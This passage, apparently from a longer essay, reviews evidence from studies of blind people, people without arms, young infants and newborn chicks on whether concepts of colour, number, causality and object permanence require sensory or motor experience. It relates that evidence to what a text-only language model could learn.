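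The best-known behavioural evidence for simulation was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants read sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" or "You handed Art the pen", and moved a hand toward or away from their bodies to indicate that a sentence made sense. They responded faster when the hand moved in the same direction as the action in the sentence. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, nearly 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds.

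A much larger test did not reproduce the effect. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, collected data in 18 laboratories, with both of the original authors taking part. Participants held down a key while listening to a sentence. A grey or black square showed which of two other keys, one nearer the body and one farther away, they should press if the sentence made sense. The team said in advance that it would treat any effect under 50 milliseconds, or 2.5%, as negligible. After exclusions, there were 1,278 participants. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and native English speakers took an average of 1,935 milliseconds to release the key whether or not the response key's direction matched the sentence's.

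Morey and colleagues rightly point out that they tested one version of one task, and that other behavioural and imaging evidence still stands. But people often cited this effect in support of embodied theories, and another researcher, Papesh, had already failed to produce it in eight of nine experiments.

Interference experiments are more informative because they disrupt simulation and test whether performance suffers. In one that Ostarek and Bottini review, visual noise made people worse at judging whether a table is round but not at judging whether it is furniture. In another, 205 people judged whether words named animate things while doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The task interfered more with judging the names of things people have more visual experience of. An experiment with 198 people and a manual task showed the same pattern for motor experience. But results for movement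 are less consistent overall, and in one study tapping a hand or foot had no effect on how people processed the corresponding verbs.

Adults probably use simulation when they can and when the question calls for it, and often manage without it. This gives more reason to doubt that a text-only model's concepts resemble human ones than to doubt that it can answer correctly. A person who pictures a round table and a model that draws on sentences about tables may both answer correctly but have quite different concepts of a table. The interference results also concern how things look and how people handle them, so there is less reason to think that answering "is nine more than seven?" depends on a picture in the way that answering "is a table round?" seems to.

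Brain damage provides a harsher test of the simulation view. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, describe a patient, J.R., whose motor areas wasted away. Over three years J.R. had increasing difficulty producing actions, but still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. Many studies of Parkinson's disease have found selective trouble with action words, but a recent one with tightly matched materials did not, according to Ostarek and Bottini. All these patients learned their concepts with working bodies, however, so their cases do not bear on the acquisition view, which can only be tested in people who never had the sense or limb in question.

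### Colour and animals without sight

John Locke thought that a person born blind could learn to call marigolds yellow but might take yellow to be a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants made consistent piles for colours such as white and pink, but blind participants did not.

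This suggests that blind people don't learn mainly by remembering descriptions, because colour is the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants used short labels for their colour piles and largely agreed on them, but their labels for shape piles were long and varied. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same strategy helped them answer correctly about sharks, whose scales are very fine. Among blind people, 55% said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted people.

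An animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The gap may also have a simpler explanation. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied, in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that typical animal colours are hard to extract from what sighted people say. People who can see have little reason to tell one another that crows are black. If that is the explanation, a text-only learner faces the same difficulty, though it has far more text in which to find the rare mentions of an animal's colour.

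Blind people know more about how colour works than about the colours of particular things. In a 2021 study that Trott describes, Kim, Bedny and others asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to name the usual colour of various things, and to say how likely two things of the same kind were to be the same colour. The blind participants agreed less about the colours, and only about half of them called bananas yellow. But like the sighted participants, they judged that two bananas or two stop signs would probably match and that two cars might well not. The two groups also made similar judgements about unfamiliar objects. Some blind participants said that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat, which is wrong about the fur but right about the skin underneath.

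Even an arbitrary-seeming intuition about colour can develop without sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. The two groups are fairly similar in competence, but the brain basis differs. Imaging work reviewed by Ostarek and Bottini found that when sighted people compare colours, activity in a visual area tracks how similar the colours are, while in people born blind, activity in areas associated with language does.

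In a related 2025 study, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs, such as a fairy-tale book, whose colours help it serve its purpose, and an instruction manual, whose colours don't. On average, sighted individuals' answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a sighted reference group, and blind individuals' answers at 0.59. Each group's answers correlated at 0.50 with GPT-4's. Both groups and GPT-4 gave more colours to objects whose colours serve a purpose.

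This suggests that text contains a good deal of what blind people know about colourfulness, but there are two reasons for caution. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, which is less certain than they imply because OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a model that also accepts images and did not publish its training data. GPT-4's explanations are also poor evidence of how it reached its answers. For example, its explanation for its answer about instruction manuals referred to most of the ones it had seen, although a model trained only on text would not have seen any.

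### Number, action and hidden objects

People can perceive colour only by sight, but they can perceive quantity through several senses, and blindness affects their sense of quantity much less. Shipra Kanjlia, Lisa Feigenson and Marina Bedny (2018) tested the approximate number sense, which is the ability to tell quantities apart without counting. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between the quantities. They used sounds so that people born blind and blindfolded sighted people could do the same task, and the two groups were equally precise. People with a more precise number sense also tend to be better at mathematics, and *Approximate Number Sense in Students With Severe Hearing Loss* (Ma, Bu and colleagues, 2021) cites the 2018 study as showing that this link holds despite differences in visual experience.

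Blind children do as well as sighted children, or better, at counting, mental arithmetic and finding the midpoint between two numbers, according to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*. They also count on their fingers less. This is hard to reconcile with accounts, such as that of Körner and colleagues, in which number knowledge begins with finger movements. Using fingers may well be a common way to learn about numbers, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

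Blind adults show a spatial effect in number tasks that psychologists take as a sign that people arrange numbers in a mental space, but the brain responses behind it differ from those of sighted people. Salillas, Graná and colleagues (2009), in *Numbers in the Blind's "Eye"*, found that numbers shifted attention at an early, sensory stage in sighted people and at a later, cognitive stage in blind people. There is some contrary evidence from children, since *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* reports a disruption in those with visual impairments. The paper starts from the close tie between number and space, so the disruption may concern how children arrange numbers in their minds more than whether they can count.

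Studying people born without arms can test whether understanding an action requires being able to imitate it. In a 2016 study, Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed five such people video clips of an actress miming familiar actions, such as playing the guitar. Each clip started very short and grew longer until the viewer could name the action. All five did as well as people with arms. A harder task showed the actor only as a dozen moving dots, and three of the five had particular trouble with arm actions. The other two did not, and the researchers concluded that vision alone could be enough even for such sparse displays.

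They changed their minds in 2023, after testing three more people. The group still recognised ordinary mimes as efficiently as controls did. But when the actions were shown as dots, the seven who lacked only upper limbs typically named 10 of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for controls, and 18 of 20 leg actions, compared with 17 for controls. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, nearly everyone recognised nearly all of them. Experience of moving one's own arms therefore seems to help mainly when the visual evidence is poor.

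A related study undermines a standard sign of simulation. People take longer to judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand when the posture would be awkward to adopt, and many researchers inferred that they imagine moving their own hands. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports the same pattern in a man born without arms, who had no hand movements of his own to imagine but was as fast and accurate as the controls.

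Understanding actions overlaps only partly with understanding causality. None of these studies is a strict enough test of the claim that the concept of causality comes from felt force, because people without arms still feel force when they push things with their feet, shoulders or heads.

The evidence on object permanence comes from blind babies. Selma Fraiberg followed ten of them in the 1960s and 1970s and found that they did not reach for a toy they could hear until well into the second half of their first year, months after sighted babies reach for things they see. Before that age, they typically did nothing to get back a toy that someone had taken from their hand, even if it kept making a noise nearby. Ann Bigelow's studies in the 1980s also found that blind children were late to search for objects.

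The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget treated searching as the sign that a child believes a hidden object still exists, and by that standard blind babies acquire the belief late. But the babies may have believed in the toy and not yet known that a sound marks the location of something they can grasp, in which case the delay was in performance rather than competence. Either way, the delay makes sense because a blind baby can't perceive a quiet toy once it leaves their hand, while a sighted baby can watch it roll away and come back. Since blind children do learn to search, sight seems to speed up the development of object permanence without being necessary for it.

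### The limit of the comparison

Everyone in these studies had other kinds of direct experience, as Harnad said of blind people, and could act on things. Much that seems purely visual has a counterpart in another sense. Blind and sighted people closely agree on how similar verbs such as "glow" and "flicker" are to each other, but Ostarek and Bottini note that the ratings mostly reflect intensity and steadiness, which sounds also have. Touch provides some of these counterparts too. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people who had to convey words by gesture produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals, but not for things they could handle. For "banana", people in both groups might start by miming peeling one. Similarly, the findings on missing limbs show that people can understand actions without simulating them with the motor system,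 but they don't rule out that people simulate what the actions look like.

This problem affects colour least. A blind person could in principle give colour words a private sensory meaning, like the man in Locke's *Essay* who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, but the brain imaging suggests that blind people don't generally store colours that way. For colour, then, a person born blind is in roughly the same position as a text-only model.

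Quantity, causality and object permanence are unlike colour in this respect, because a blind person can experience them through touch. She can count taps on her arm, feel a door open when she pushes it, and find a ball again by groping under the cup. Nobody in these studies had to learn any of the three concepts from language alone. The human evidence is therefore strong against the claim that any of them needs sight or hands in particular. It cannot count against the view that acquiring them requires some sense and some way of acting, but no particular one.

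Colour offers text-only models less support than it first appears to. Kim and colleagues cite the case of Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s. Kelli knew that colours belong to physical things and can be perceived only with the eyes. But she had been handling physical things all her life, so she already knew what sort of thing has a colour. A text-only model also has to learn from text what a physical thing is.

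## What young infants know about number, cause and hidden objects

Young infants have had far less experience of any kind than the people in the studies of blindness and missing limbs. A four-month-old sees reasonably well but can't crawl, has just begun to reach for things, and understands hardly any words. If infants that young have expectations about number, cause or hidden objects, those expectations don't depend on language or on skill with the hands.

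Piaget judged babies by whether they search for hidden objects, and by that standard even sighted babies have no concept of a lasting object until about nine months. Younger babies don't search for a toy under a cloth, though they can lift a cloth and grasp a toy. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) suggested that these babies may know the toy is still there but be unable to combine the two actions. To find out, they needed a test that required only looking.

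### The drawbridge experiments

The researchers tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and 12 days. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A hinged wooden screen lay flat on the stage floor. It swung up and away from the infant like a drawbridge, turning 180 degrees until it lay flat on the other side, and then swung back.

The experimenters repeated this until the infant lost interest, a procedure called habituation. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. Habituation ended when total looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half the total for the first three. For example, if an infant's first three looks lasted 30, 25 and 20 seconds, habituation ended once three consecutive looks totaled 37.5 seconds or less. Habituation took about seven trials on average.

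Then a yellow box appeared behind the screen, and the infant saw two alternating events. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees, and came back. In the impossible event, the screen went through the full 180 degrees as if the box had vanished, then came back to reveal the box in the same place. To stage this, the experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch unnoticed to a second stage with no box. Observers who could not see the stage pressed a button for as long as the infant looked.

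The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. If they had forgotten the box, they should have looked longer at the possible event, because only that event contained a new movement. A control group of 22 infants saw the same movements with the box to one side, out of the screen's way, and had no overall preference. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to continue to exist in the same place and a solid screen not to pass through it.

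Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, then tested younger babies. Twelve infants aged about four and a half months looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and the possible one for 17.7. Twelve others, who saw the same movements without the box, looked for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds respectively. At three and a half months there was no overall effect, but when Baillargeon separated the babies who had habituated quickly from those who had not, the nine quick ones looked longer at the impossible event (23.8 seconds, compared with 14.7 for the possible one).

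Dividing a sample after seeing the data can produce false effects, so she repeated the test with 24 new infants and a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box. The twelve quick habituators again looked longer at the impossible event, and the slow ones again did not. This makes the split much more believable, though the positive evidence at this age still comes from only 21 babies across the two experiments.

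### Surprise or preference?

Looking time records that a baby is looking and leaves open why. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, worked out how the drawbridge result could arise in a baby who knows nothing about hidden boxes. They treated looking time as a general level L plus or minus three effects: CS for a change in the screen's movement since habituation, CB for a change in whether there is a box, and P for impossibility. An effect counts as plus when the change or impossibility is present and as minus when it is absent. For a baby habituated to the full rotation with no box,

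looking at the impossible event = L − CS + CB + P

looking at the possible event = L + CS + CB − P

and the difference is 2P − 2CS. Baillargeon's explanation is that P is positive. But the difference is also positive if P is zero and CS is negative, which means that the baby prefers the movement it has already seen. Babies do sometimes prefer familiar things, especially when they haven't finished taking them in.

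Infants may look longer at the screen's full rotation because it seems to pass impossibly through the box, or because they have seen that rotation before. To separate the two explanations, researchers can habituate other babies to the short rotation with the box, so that the impossible rotation is the new one. Averaging the looking-time differences of the two groups then cancels the effect of familiarity, assuming it is the same size in both, and leaves only the effect of impossibility. Bogartz and colleagues used this design with 36 infants and found that novelty and familiarity accounted for their looking, while impossibility did not. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarization trials were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation.

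Other studies reached similar conclusions. Cashon and Cohen (2000), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, showed computer animations to 48 infants and found that they responded to perceptual novelty. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999), in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon*, left out habituation. The infants looked longer at the full rotation whether or not a box was in the way, which suggests that babies simply like to watch more movement.

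These are serious results, but neither explanation fits all the data. Babies who prefer more movement, or familiar movement, should also have preferred the full rotation in Baillargeon's 1987 control group, and they did not. (In the 1985 control group, babies who saw the full rotation first did prefer it, but only on the first pair of trials.) If familiarity were the explanation, slow habituators should have looked longer at the full rotation, because they probably hadn't finished taking it in, but the quick habituators did instead.

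A more convincing reply came from Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004), who tested four-month-olds without habituation or familiarization trials in *Young infants' reasoning about hidden objects*. The infants still looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen. Preferences created by earlier trials therefore can't explain all such findings, though they could still explain the drawbridge result.

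Other measures have given mixed results. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, compared six-month-olds' reactions to a plainly new object and to one that the experimenters had secretly switched. Looking time rose equally for both, so it could not separate novelty from a broken expectation. But the infants looked at other people more after the secret switch, so they apparently noticed the difference. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* (2020) measured pupil size and found signs that infants expected hidden objects at 18 months but none at 10 months. Since many ten-month-olds already lift cloths to find toys, the pupil measure probably misses something they know.

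The remaining disagreement is narrower than it sounds. In *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata* (2000), Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues wrote that most researchers now thought Piaget had been wrong to deny young infants any representations, and that the dispute was about what infants represent when an object is out of sight. That dispute continues, and *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (2024) describes the causes of longer looking as still hotly debated. The drawbridge experiment is weak evidence by itself, but together with later work it makes a fairly good case that infants keep some record of a hidden object by about four months. It is less certain that they also reason that solids can't pass through each other. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood found that even two-year-olds fail when they have to use that principle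 to search for something.

### Telling many from more

The infant evidence is stronger for approximate number, because experimenters can control what else differs between the displays. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, habituated 16 six-month-olds to pictures of either 8 or 16 dots and then showed them both numbers. Because 16 dots usually cover more area than 8, the dots in the 8-dot habituation pictures had twice the average area, so that both groups saw the same total amount of black. All the test dots were the same size and equally dense. Babies who responded only to the amount of black would therefore have reacted to the test pictures in the same way whichever number they had seen before.

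Twelve of the 16 infants looked longer at the new number, for an average of 6.2 seconds against 4.7. When Xu and Spelke repeated the experiment with 8 and 12 dots, another 16 infants showed no difference in looking time.

This dependence on ratio is characteristic of the approximate number sense. A standard way to model it is to suppose that a quantity *n* produces a noisy internal estimate whose standard deviation is *kn*, so larger quantities produce proportionally more scatter. The separation between two quantities, measured against their combined noise, is then

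*d* = |*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*k*√(*n*₁² + *n*₂²)).

This gives 0.45/*k* for 8 versus 16 and for 4 versus 8. It gives only 0.28/*k* for 8 versus 12, even though 8 and 12 are as far apart as 4 and 8.

Precision improves with age. Psychologists express it as a Weber fraction, the smallest relative difference that someone can reliably detect. Hyde and Spelke (2010) list ratios of 1:2 at six months, 2:3 at nine months, 3:4 in preschool children and 7:8 in adults, which correspond to Weber fractions of 100%, 50%, 33% and 14%. Xu and Arriaga (2007), in *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants*, likewise found that ten-month-olds could tell 8 from 12 but not 8 from 10.

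Even newborns may have a rough version of this ability. Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, tested 48 babies who were on average 49 hours old. For two minutes the babies heard syllables in groups of a fixed size, such as "tu" four times or "ba" twelve times. The sounds continued while the babies saw pictures of either 4 or 12 coloured shapes. Of the 16 babies tested with these numbers, 15 looked longer at the picture whose number matched the sounds. The result was the same for 6 and 18, but the preference was weak for 4 and 8, where 11 of 16 babies showed it.

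A sequence of syllables does not resemble a picture of shapes, and the experimenters also controlled for duration and size. If newborns match them by number, their sense of quantity is not tied to sight or hearing. That would count against the view that number concepts consist of traces of particular perceptions, since the babies were only about two days old and had little time to form such traces. Some caution is needed, though, because the experimenters had to exclude another 50 newborns, mostly for fussing or falling asleep. Also, nobody had shown that older infants spontaneously match large numbers across the senses. Izard and colleagues suggest this may be because older infants pay more attention to the differences between sights and sounds.

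### Can babies add?

An approximate sense of number can't support exact arithmetic, but Karen Wynn reported in 1992 that five-month-olds could add and subtract small numbers. Macmillan's *Infants' understanding of addition* describes the procedure. A baby sees one doll on a stage, and a screen comes up to hide it. A hand carries a second doll behind the screen and comes out empty. The screen then drops to reveal either two dolls or only one. Babies looked longer when there was only one. Other babies saw a hand take one of two dolls away, and they looked longer when two were still there.

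These results might mean only that babies expect the number to change when a hand adds or removes something. Wynn therefore showed 16 infants the addition ending in either two or three objects, according to Down To Earth's *And now calculating babies*. The infants looked longer at three. The whole study included 64 infants, according to Education Week's *Q & A* (1992).

Familiarity could explain this result too, because the wrong outcome in each test matches how the stage looked at the start, with one doll in the addition test and two in the subtraction test. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, tested this explanation and reproduced Wynn's result when they used her fairly lenient statistics. A stricter analysis showed that boys and girls had behaved differently, and that the boys had not done what Wynn would have predicted. Slater, Bremner and colleagues (2010),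 in *The role of perceptual and cognitive processes in addition–subtraction studies*, found evidence against the familiarity explanation. After briefly seeing one or two toys, five-month-olds clearly preferred a new display, and a preference for novelty would have made Wynn's infants look longer at the correct outcome.

Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, described Wynn's result as "oft-replicated", and a later meta-analysis supports her. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, combined 12 studies with 550 infants and found that infants looked longer at wrong outcomes by about a third of a standard deviation. The three, including Moore, who had proposed the familiarity explanation, thought some publication bias was likely, but not enough to remove the effect. The effect is therefore real, but the meta-analysis doesn't establish what causes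 it.

A baby does not need the concept of two to produce Wynn's result. Simon, Hespos and Rochat replicated the finding in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic* and pointed out that knowledge of how physical objects behave could explain it as well as arithmetic could. A baby might keep one mental record for each doll, "this one" and "that one", and react when a record has no matching doll. Spelke (2000) treats Wynn's experiment as evidence of infants' knowledge of objects.

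The way infants handle very small numbers supports this interpretation. Hyde and Spelke report that six-month-olds can tell 8 from 16 but, under the same controls, typically fail to tell 1 from 2, even though the ratio is the same. Xu and Spelke suggest that infants track up to about three things as individuals and treat larger groups as a collection with a rough size. Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke (2004) conclude that neither system provides exact whole numbers. Young infants can therefore tell amounts apart, which is the first of the abilities that make up a concept of quantity, but they have nothing equivalent to the successor principle.

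### One brick hits another

The main evidence about infants and causality comes from a simple animation. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed adults one shape moving toward another and stopping when it reached it, at which point the second shape immediately moved off. Adults see the first shape launch the second, although neither shape actually pushes the other. If the second shape waits half a second before it moves, the impression largely disappears.

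Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested whether six-month-olds see a similar difference. As Baillargeon's *Infants' Physical World* describes the experiment, one group of infants habituated to a film of a red brick launching a green one, and another group to the same film with a half-second delay. Each group then saw its film in reverse. Both reversals changed the direction of movement and made the green brick move first. For a viewer who sees launching as causal, reversing the launching film also changes which brick pushes the other. The delayed film contains no push, so reversing it can't have this effect. Infants in the launching group regained more interest than those in the delay group.

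The design is clever because the movement reverses equally in both films, but not everyone is convinced. Stephen Butterfill, a philosopher who describes the experiment in his lecture notes, doubts that it is strong evidence that infants perceive causal interactions. For example, continuous motion might be easier to remember in detail than motion with a gap in it, which would make its reversal more striking. Muentener and Carey (2010), in *Infants' causal representations of state change events*, think that several lines of evidence together show a causal understanding of launching by six and a half months. They take no position on whether this understanding is innate or, as Leslie Cohen and his collaborators argued, learned.

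*Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, Li and Carey, 2022) cites evidence that even three-month-olds react with surprise when a person reaches for an object and it changes without contact. Babies that age do not yet reach competently for things themselves.

However, these findings fall well short of showing that infants can distinguish intervention from correlation. A baby could expect contact before movement without understanding that pushing a barometer needle down won't bring a storm. The only cues in the launching film are timing and contact, and they mislead adults into seeing a cause where there is only animation. Infants may reliably detect one common kind of cause without any general notion of what would happen if someone changed something.

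### Chicks that have never seen anything hidden

In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) attribute these abilities to a small number of systems that appear early in life and also exist in other species. The system for objects works on three principles: objects move as connected wholes, follow unbroken paths, and don't affect each other at a distance. Spelke has long argued that humans are born with such principles. Baillargeon (1987) allowed that infants might instead be born with a way of learning them quickly, perhaps from watching their own hands pass in front of things.

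Experiments on four-month-olds can't show which of these views is right, because a baby of that age has already been awake for roughly 1,000 hours. Researchers can't raise a human baby in a world where nothing ever goes out of sight, but they can do this with chicks, which see and walk soon after hatching. Chicks also imprint on the first conspicuous object they see, following it as they would a mother hen, so an experimenter can hide the object and see where the chick goes.

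Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, let chicks watch an object disappear and then choose between two screens. The screens differed in height, width or slant, so that only one could have hidden the object. The chicks consistently went to the screen that could have hidden it, including chicks that had never touched or pecked the object.

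Justin Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, controlled everything the chicks saw. Chicks raised in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another still succeeded on tests of object permanence. Other chicks grew up watching objects disappear in one place and reappear in another, thousands of times, without ever seeing an object behave normally when hidden. They too searched as though hidden objects stayed where they were, which is hard to explain if chicks learn object permanence from what they see.

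Chicks can also keep track of small numbers of hidden objects. In *Arithmetic in newborn chicks* (2009), Rosa Rugani and colleagues raised chicks with five identical objects and tested them on the third or fourth day after hatching. When three objects disappeared behind one screen and two behind another, the chicks went to the three, even when the experimenters equalized total surface area or contour length. The experimenters then moved some objects from one screen to the other in full view. For example, if four objects were behind the left screen and one behind the right, moving two across left two on the left and three on the right, although the chick had never seen either final group whole. The chicks chose the larger final group. As with Wynn's babies, keeping a record of each object could be enough for this.

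The evidence from chicks is thinner for causality. Elena Mascalzoni and colleagues reported in 2010 that newly hatched chicks preferred to approach an object that set another moving by hitting it, rather than the object that was hit. But the first object also moved by itself, as animals do, so the chicks may have approached it as a possible companion.

The experiments in which chicks search for hidden objects avoid one weakness of looking-time studies, because a chick that walks to a screen can't be choosing between two visible events. But they are limited as evidence about people. The ancestors of chickens and humans separated more than 300 million years ago, and a chick has to follow its mother within hours of hatching, while a human baby has months to learn before it can move around on its own. Although chicks have this knowledge when they hatch, babies might acquire it by watching.

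### What infants have that a text-only model lacks

The infant studies make it unlikely that anyone has to learn object permanence by losing and finding toys, or quantity by handling piles of things. Babies react to hidden boxes before they can search for them. This weakens the claim that concepts require skilled action, but babies do simpler things from the start, such as turning their eyes and heads toward what interests them and waving their arms in front of their faces. None of the experiments tested babies who lacked this experience.

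Babies don't need to crawl to understand something about hidden objects, but this doesn't show that a text-only model can understand them without a body. Babies have senses, and probably also brains that evolution has prepared for a world of solid, lasting things. A text-only model has neither, so whatever it knows about hidden objects has to come from sentences, and babies' early success is only weak evidence about whether sentences contain enough information.

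The chick experiments make it hard to defend a strong version of the embodied view, in which each individual must build its concepts from its own experience. A chick can apparently have object permanence without ever having seen an object go out of sight and come back. But it inherited that ability from ancestors that lived among real objects and did better if they kept track of them.

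## What children later gain from acting and from language

Piaget thought that babies build object permanence through action. In his account, a young baby doesn't separate a toy from the sight of it, and a slightly older one ties it to whatever she did to get it. Only after months of reaching, dropping and searching does she treat the toy as a thing that could be anywhere, regardless of what she does. The looking-time experiments suggest that this knowledge begins earlier than he thought. But action could still improve on what babies start with, and Piaget's best evidence that it does is that babies often search for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere.

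An experimenter hides a toy under cloth A several times, and a baby of eight or nine months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it under cloth B, next to A, while the baby watches. Many babies reach for A again. Piaget concluded from this A-not-B error that the baby still thought of the toy as the thing she finds at A.

The A-not-B error may reveal less about how babies understand objects than Piaget supposed. In *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) note that babies do worse the longer they have to wait before searching. If a baby believed that the toy belonged at A, a few seconds' wait shouldn't matter, so the problem could be a weak memory or trouble holding back a practised reach. Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues reported in 1999 that babies make the same error when there is no hidden toy and the experimenter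 just draws attention to one lid and then another. Adele Diamond attributed the improvement with age to the growth of the prefrontal cortex, in which case babies' own actions would contribute little to it.

### Crawling and searching

If Piaget was right, babies who move around should search better than babies of the same age who don't. Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos tested this in 1988 with infants aged eight and a half months. Some crawled on hands and knees, some couldn't crawl but had spent time in wheeled walkers, and some had no way of moving around. After a three-second wait, 76% of those with at least nine weeks of crawling or walker experience searched correctly at B, compared with 13% of those with none.

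This design rules out age as the explanation but not maturity, since babies who crawl early may have brains that are ahead in other ways. Babies in walkers and babies who crawl late both help address this problem, the former because an adult decides when a baby uses a walker. Anderson and colleagues cite unpublished data from Beijing, where infants began crawling two to four months later than North American norms and improved at searching once they had some crawling practice, whatever their age. They also describe seven infants with spina bifida, which delays crawling, who found the toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and on 64% afterwards.

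Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. Infants who keep their eyes on the hiding place are more likely to find the toy, and crawlers seem less distractible, so crawling may help mainly by teaching babies where to look. Babies who crawled on their bellies did no better than those who couldn't move around. Kermoian and Campos suggested that belly crawling takes so much effort that babies have little attention left for their surroundings.

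Bai and Bertenthal's experiment gives some reason to think that attention isn't the whole explanation. They hid an object under one of two differently coloured cups, then moved the baby to the opposite side of the table, so the cup on her left was now on her right. Infants who crawled on hands and knees found the object on 72% of first trials, and infants who couldn't crawl on 25%. When the experimenters turned the table instead, the groups did equally well. Greater attention should have helped the crawlers both times, whereas their practice in allowing for their own movement would help only when they themselves were moved.

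The babies in these studies were not randomly assigned to crawl or not. Researchers studying fear of heights came close to random assignment by giving some infants who couldn't yet crawl a joystick-driven motorised cart. Those infants later reacted more strongly to a drop than infants without a cart. Anderson and colleagues, who include Campos, acknowledge that the link between crawling and search had not been tested as rigorously. Moving about probably helps babies search, but the evidence doesn't show that crawling gives them the idea that hidden things exist. A baby who picks the wrong cup after forgetting to reverse left and right may still be quite sure that the object is under one of the cups.

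For a text-only model, knowing that a hidden object still exists is a different task from tracking where it is relative to a moving observer. If Anna's ball is under the left cup and she walks to the opposite side of the table, the ball still exists and hasn't moved, but it is now on her right. A writer can state both facts, though people seldom write down the second.

### Making things happen

A similar idea to Piaget's holds that babies learn what a cause is by causing things to happen. This is hard to test because babies of three or four months can hardly pick anything up. Amy Needham and her colleagues worked around this by giving babies "sticky mittens", which are covered in Velcro so that a toy sticks to the baby's hand when she swats it.

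*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) describes a 2012 experiment in which David Rakison and Lance Krogh gave mittens to infants of four and a half months. One group played with toys that stuck to their mittens, and another played with toys that didn't stick. Both groups then watched a red ball run into a green one until they lost interest, and saw the causal sequence reversed. Only the infants who had worn sticky mittens responded to the reversal as a change in what caused what.

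The comparison controls for age and for the novelty of wearing mittens. It doesn't fully separate acting from seeing, because a baby whose toys stick to her hand also sees many more cases of one thing touching and moving another. The two kinds of mitten may also differ in how well they hold a baby's attention. In a different study that van den Berg and Gredebäck review, infants in sticky mittens looked at the toys 26% of the time, and infants in ordinary mittens 46%. That difference is in the wrong direction to explain Rakison and Krogh's result, but it shows that the training changes more than what babies do with their hands.

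A more serious limitation is that the infants' new ability didn't carry over to novel situations. Someone with a general concept of cause should recognise one ball pushing another whether or not the balls resembled her own toys. It is also unclear whether the mittens improve movement itself. *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) followed 96 three-month-olds in Sweden and found that two weeks of training didn't make them better at reaching.

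Even younger infants seem to understand something about causes without any training. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed three-month-olds a film of a person reaching over a barrier to a ball, which lit up when she touched it. They then showed films without the barrier. In one, the person reached straight for the ball, and in another her hand still followed the same high curve, which now wasted effort. Infants looked at the wasteful reach for an average of 15.4 seconds and at the direct one for 12.4. Infants who had first seen the barrier out of the way looked slightly longer at the direct reach, so the others weren't simply drawn to curves.

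The researchers then edited the film so that the hand stopped just short of the ball and the light came on half a second later. The infants no longer showed a preference for the wasteful reach. Liu and colleagues infer that the infants had thought the person was making the ball light up, and that a reach counts as wasteful only if it has a goal. They suggest that sticky mittens work by turning a grasp, whose mechanics a baby can't see, into simple contact, which the baby already understands.

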